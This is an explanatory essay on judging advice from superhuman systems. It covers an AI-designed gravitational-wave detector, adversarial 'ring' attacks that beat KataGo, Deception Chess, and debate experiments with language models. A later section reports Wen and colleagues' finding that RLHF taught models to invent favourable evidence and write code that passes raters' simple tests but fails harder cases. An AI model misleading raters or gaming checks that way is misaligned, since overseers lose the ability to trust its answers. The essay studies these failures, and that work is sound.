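An AI-designed instrument can look as strange as an AI-written proof, but no proof-checking kernel can certify it. Gravitational-wave detectors such as LIGO send laser light along arms several kilometres long and measure changes in length much smaller than a proton. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025) used a program to search for better layouts of lasers, mirrors and other parts. The program adjusted a large, complicated arrangement step by step to improve its simulated sensitivity. For some kinds of event, the best designs would let astronomers observe up to 50 times the volume of the universe they can now. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, they could detect those events up to nearly four times as far away.

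Rana Adhikari, who has worked on LIGO for many years, told Quanta Magazine that people could not understand the program's first designs, which had no symmetry or beauty. He would have called one of them ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. But the simulation showed that the design worked, so he and his colleagues spent months finding out why. The program had added a ring three kilometres long, in which light circulates before it reaches the sensor. The ring seemed to use a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

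The simulation was a real check because it calculated the noise from well-tested physics, and other physicists can repeat it with different software. But it tests a design only against the effects its programmers included. A real mirror has flaws and scatters light in unplanned directions, and a complicated layout may be impossible to keep aligned. A search program can also favour designs that score well because of an error in the simulation, much as an AI might exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, although Lean's rules are exact and any simulation of a detector is an approximation.

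Physicists can test the whole design at once only by building the detector, which would take many years and a great deal of money. They therefore have a practical reason to understand a design before they rely on it. Now that they know what the ring is for, they can work out which mirror flaws would spoil the effect, and test the principle in a small laboratory experiment before anyone builds three kilometres of vacuum pipe.

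## Telling good advice from bad when the adviser is stronger

Lean's kernel can catch an error in a proof that nobody has read. Most superhuman advice has no such check, and some of it is wrong. The recipient has to decide which recommendations to reject, even though she couldn't have produced the good ones herself. This is even harder if the adviser is working against her, or if its training rewarded answers that merely sound right.

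### The ring attack on KataGo

KataGo is far stronger than any human Go player, but it has badly misjudged certain positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program to find such positions. This program learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

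The first version of the attacking program exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the official count still favoured the attacker. This worked in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo searched ahead very little or not at all. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and repeated the training, and the new attacking program found a more serious weakness.

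This time the attacker starts with a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside, captures it by filling every empty point next to it, and wins the game. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but evaluates it as safe. It typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. By then the position may have been lost for many moves, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

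KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when it searched about 4,000 positions per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate is enough to play much better than the best humans. It still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, a search that can take a powerful home computer over an hour.

The attacking program is not good at Go. *Human games* records that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice player, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* calls his colleague Kellin Pelrine a strong amateur. Pelrine learned the program's strategy by studying its games, then beat a top KataGo bot in 14 of 15 online games without computer help. He captured the ring in the other game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a top human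 player would beat almost anyone.

Players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. KataGo's track record was a poor guide because it came from games in which nobody was trying to build such rings. If a ring decided one ordinary game in 10,000, that record would still look almost perfect, but Pelrine could build a decisive ring in nearly every game he played.

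### Defences against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original attacking program soon won almost no games. But after further training against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of 400 games.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The table shows how often an attacker won when the defended engine searched about 65,000 positions per move.

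| Defence | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on ring positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which the attacker and the engine trained against each other in turn | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

All three attackers used some version of the ring. People can hardly tell the versions apart and can defend against each equally easily, but an engine that had learned to handle one version often failed against the next. The researchers also found an unrelated trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, after which a rule against repeating positions stops it from taking stones back. The attacker using this trick won 91% of its games against a December 2023 version of KataGo, though it did less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

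The result with the other network makes KataGo's type of network a less likely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. An engine that trains only against copies of itself may learn a way of judging whether groups are safe that works in its own games but fails on rings.

Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz in August 2026 that the ring attack no longer works because KataGo has trained on the positions it used to misjudge. This fits Tseng's finding that a known attack is easy to defend against. But players who try the ring attack and fail have not tested whether a newly trained attacker would succeed. Morse believes that KataGo still misjudges many kinds of position, most of them harder for people to understand than the ring.

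### Rejecting an engine's move

Strong and weak players use the Go engine KataGo very differently, according to Morse. In commentaries on his world championship games, Shin Jin-seo sometimes mentions KataGo's recommendation, says he believes it is an error, and gives the move he thinks is correct. Morse finds that weaker players tend to be far too confident that a move is right if KataGo agrees.

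Morse doesn't say how often Shin's corrections are right, and game results would reveal little about this. He thinks most of KataGo's remaining errors are small, like those that decide a game between two engines by a point.

Morse's account of the July match suggests when Shin should trust himself over KataGo. Morse thinks Shin was better than KataGo at working out sequences of moves but much worse at judging the positions they led to. Shin could foresee two completely different outcomes, each leaving him seven to nine points ahead, but could not tell which was better. If Morse is right, Shin has good reason to override KataGo when he has found a specific sequence it missed, and much less reason when he simply prefers the resulting position. Edwards's chess blockade and Beven's forecast that Hurricane Melissa would stay offshore were overrides of the first kind.

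A player can also test a specific sequence by entering it move by move. If KataGo's evaluation shifts in her favour after the key move, the engine had probably overlooked it. But with the ring, the evaluation hardly changed until it was too late, so to be certain, a player would have to continue until one side had captured the stones.

An apparent error may also be deliberate. Morse once studied a game that KataGo had played against itself and thought the program had overlooked a clever move about 50 moves ahead. The person who ran the game still had the engine's figures, which showed that KataGo had accounted for the move and allowed it because that was the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point.

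When Morse studies with KataGo, he makes a prediction before he looks at the answer. He might predict that changing the order of moves will gain half a point, find that it loses three, and try to work out why. Because he predicts first, he can see how often his objections are right. There is still fairly little research on this skill, at least in chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi found that recent studies concentrate on evaluating positions and choosing moves, and less often examine whether players or programs can predict when they are likely to be wrong.

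A player does not have to be as strong as Shin to override an engine correctly. Tony Wang was right to ignore the ring attacker's success against KataGo and defend his stones. A novice who knows about rings could correctly reject KataGo's 99% win estimate in a position where one threatens its stones, but would be wrong to reject its advice almost anywhere else.

### Choosing among advisers who may be lying

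In 2023 a few amateur chess players tried a game they called Deception Chess, in which some advisers, unlike KataGo, are meant to mislead. A weak player faces a computer opponent that should normally win, while three stronger players give advice in a shared chat. One adviser wants the weak player to win and the other two want the player to lose, but the player doesn't know who is who. The game was meant to resemble a future in which people ask AI systems stronger than themselves how to make AI safe, without knowing which answers are honest.

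In the first game, the weak player won. The two liars gave mostly good advice in the first half to gain trust. One of them then proposed a pawn advance that was a serious mistake, and hardly anyone objected. Later the honest adviser recommended a poor queen move, and a liar accidentally helped by arguing for a better one. Near the end, the honest adviser wanted to give up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, but everyone found this suspicious and the player chose another move. After the game, the player still thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

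The second player was new to chess and had a much stronger group of advisers. Twice, confusion about chess notation may have led the player to make the wrong move. With time running out, a liar suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but the player captured it at once, lost the queen and was soon checkmated. The player said afterwards that the adviser who suggested the capture had obviously been lying, but may have realised this from the blunder.

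The organiser ran only these two games, and one win in two is compatible with a true chance of winning anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Nobody tested how the same players would have done alone or with only the honest adviser, so the games don't show whether the advice helped. The wider gap in skill may have helped the liars in the second game, because the advisers could seldom discuss more than a move or two with a beginner and had to appeal to general principles. But the time pressure and the confusion about notation could also explain the loss.

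The rejected pawn sacrifice does illustrate why dishonest advisers make good advice harder to use. Suppose that an honest adviser's suggestions look strange 10% of the time and a liar's 30% of the time. If two of the three advisers are liars, the chance that a strange suggestion comes from the honest one is

(1/3 × 0.10) / (1/3 × 0.10 + 2/3 × 0.30) = 0.14

The player is right to be suspicious of surprising advice, but that suspicion will lead them to reject the honest adviser's most surprising ideas. A clever liar will also learn to make bad moves look ordinary.

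An adviser can mislead people without intending to. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a language model may be deceived by malicious content and pass it on to the user. The study therefore treats a model's ability to resist persuasion as part of its safety as an adviser, along with how it uses its own power to persuade.

### Letting two advisers argue

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can find the truth more easily when two strong advisers argue against each other. The advisers were two copies of a language model. They debated questions about science-fiction stories, which they could read but the people judging could not. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one.

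In a debate, each model argued for a different answer over three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. The models could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser assigned to argue for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

| Judges | No adviser | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% correct | 88% correct |
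| Language models | 48% correct | 54% correct | 76% correct |

Debate brought the human judges close to the 89% that people scored in earlier research when they could read the story themselves. The judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better than with a single adviser.

Khan and colleagues found that language models acting as judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. In a debate, being persuasive helped the model with the correct answer more, presumably because it could quote the passage that settled the question, while its opponent had to explain that passage away. A single adviser had no opponent to point out what it had left out.

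The single adviser in this experiment was unusually bad, because a judge who always believed it would have been right only half the time. Someone who follows an honest machine that is right 95% of the time would do better than the human judges did with debate. Debate is more useful when nobody knows how accurate or honest the adviser is.

The judges were also at a disadvantage only because they could not see the story, and they could easily understand any quotation a debater showed them. The second Deception Chess player could see the whole board but could not follow the arguments about it. The judge of a debate about a 60,000-page proof might be in the same position, and no program can verify a claim about strategy the way it can verify a quotation.

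A more recent study suggests that people who talk to a single model have only limited protection against false claims. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had language models argue for true and false answers in conversations with people. When people were unsure, the models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Arguing for a falsehood was relatively less effective with people already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so they were both confident and right on only about 12% of questions.

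Arguing for the truth helped human persuaders more than it helped the models. This may be because the models were more persuasive in general. If so, the advantage of arguing for the truth could shrink further as models improve. Khan and colleagues found the opposite in debates, where someone always argued back.

### Training a model to win approval

An adviser may learn to persuade without anyone asking it to. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict these ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. If raters can't tell which answers are correct, this training rewards answers that look correct.

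Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects answers whose correctness is known. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Human raters had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after this training.

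The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using general ratings of chatbot answers and the other using people's judgments of arguments in this task.

| Task and training | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate before | Raters' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
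| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers and programs were barely more likely to be correct. After the question-answering model was trained on the task ratings, raters misjudged its answers more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They accepted 65% of its wrong answers, up from 41% before the training.

The question-answering model had learned to select or invent favourable evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers. The programs had become harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, and the trained model's programs often passed these but failed on harder cases.

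The models were small and are now long out of date, and three minutes is very little time to check an answer against a passage of several thousand words. For the programs, Wen and colleagues trained the model by rewarding any program that passed its two simplest tests, rather than by using human ratings. This imitated how people had judged programs in a pilot study. More capable models would make fewer mistakes, but raters might also find the remaining ones harder to notice.

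### What raters teach a stronger model

Human ratings cause a further problem once a model knows more than its raters. Suppose that the model can give two kinds of answer to some question. If p is the chance that an answer is correct, and raters approve a share a of the correct answers of that kind and a share b of the wrong ones, then

expected approval = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose familiar answers are correct 70% of the time, and raters approve 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Their expected approval rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. Unfamiliar answers are correct 95% of the time, but raters approve only 50% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones because the answers look strange. Their expected approval rate is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.485. Training on these ratings would teach the model to favor familiar answers, although they are wrong six times as often.

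Training on human ratings could have discouraged some of AlphaGo's good moves. In 2016 a strong player rating its moves one at a time might well have marked down move 37, and most teachers would have rejected its early 3-3 invasions. AlphaGo improved beyond its human examples through self-play, which rewarded moves that helped it win. Without a result like winning to learn from, a model may never give the advice that would prove its raters wrong.

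Raters who defer to the model cause a different problem. Suppose they approve 90% of confident answers, whether or not they are correct, and 50% of answers that express doubt. The model then gets no more approval for a correct confident answer than for a wrong one, and it gets more approval for a confident guess than for expressing uncertainty. Telling raters to trust a superhuman model more would replace one error with another. Raters need to approve correct answers more often than wrong ones even when the correct answers look stranger, which takes the same calibrated trust that doctors and Go players need when they use a machine's advice.

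A developer can measure how accurate raters are by mixing in questions with known answers, as Wen and colleagues did. This gives the approval rates in the formula, but only for questions that someone can already answer. Raters may behave differently on harder ones.

### Making answers easier to judge

Researchers have proposed several ways to help raters who know less than the model. One is debate, in which raters would judge an answer only after another model had argued against it. Khan's experiment supports using debate for questions that a short quotation can settle.

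A simpler method is to have a model write a critique listing the flaws in an answer. It relies on the idea that recognising a flaw is easier than finding the right answer. A rater with three minutes might not notice that a quotation is invented, but could look it up in seconds if a critique pointed to it. The critique can also be wrong, and a rater who can't judge it may need a second critique to check the first. Repeating this leads back to something like a debate.

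Khan's experiment gives some indirect evidence about critiques. Some debaters used a model's criticism to revise their arguments, while others produced several arguments and submitted the most persuasive. Judges found the revised arguments less persuasive, which Khan and colleagues take as a sign that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument. They did not test whether critiques help people find errors.

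A third proposal is to train the model to give answers that a weaker person or program can check, and to reward it only when the check succeeds. How well this works depends on how much the check covers. Lean's kernel checks every step of a formal proof, so the model isn't penalized for a valid argument that looks strange. The raters in Wen's experiment could run the programs on a few simple tests, but these covered too little, and the model learned to pass them without solving the problem. The problems came from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per problem, and training on all of those tests would have made this much harder to do.

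Some researchers hope to detect misleading answers by examining activity inside the model instead of asking people to judge the answers. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had almost perfectly detected when a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs was doing so. It did no better than chance on their own models, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. KataGo's defences similarly worked against the attacks they were built for but not against later ones.
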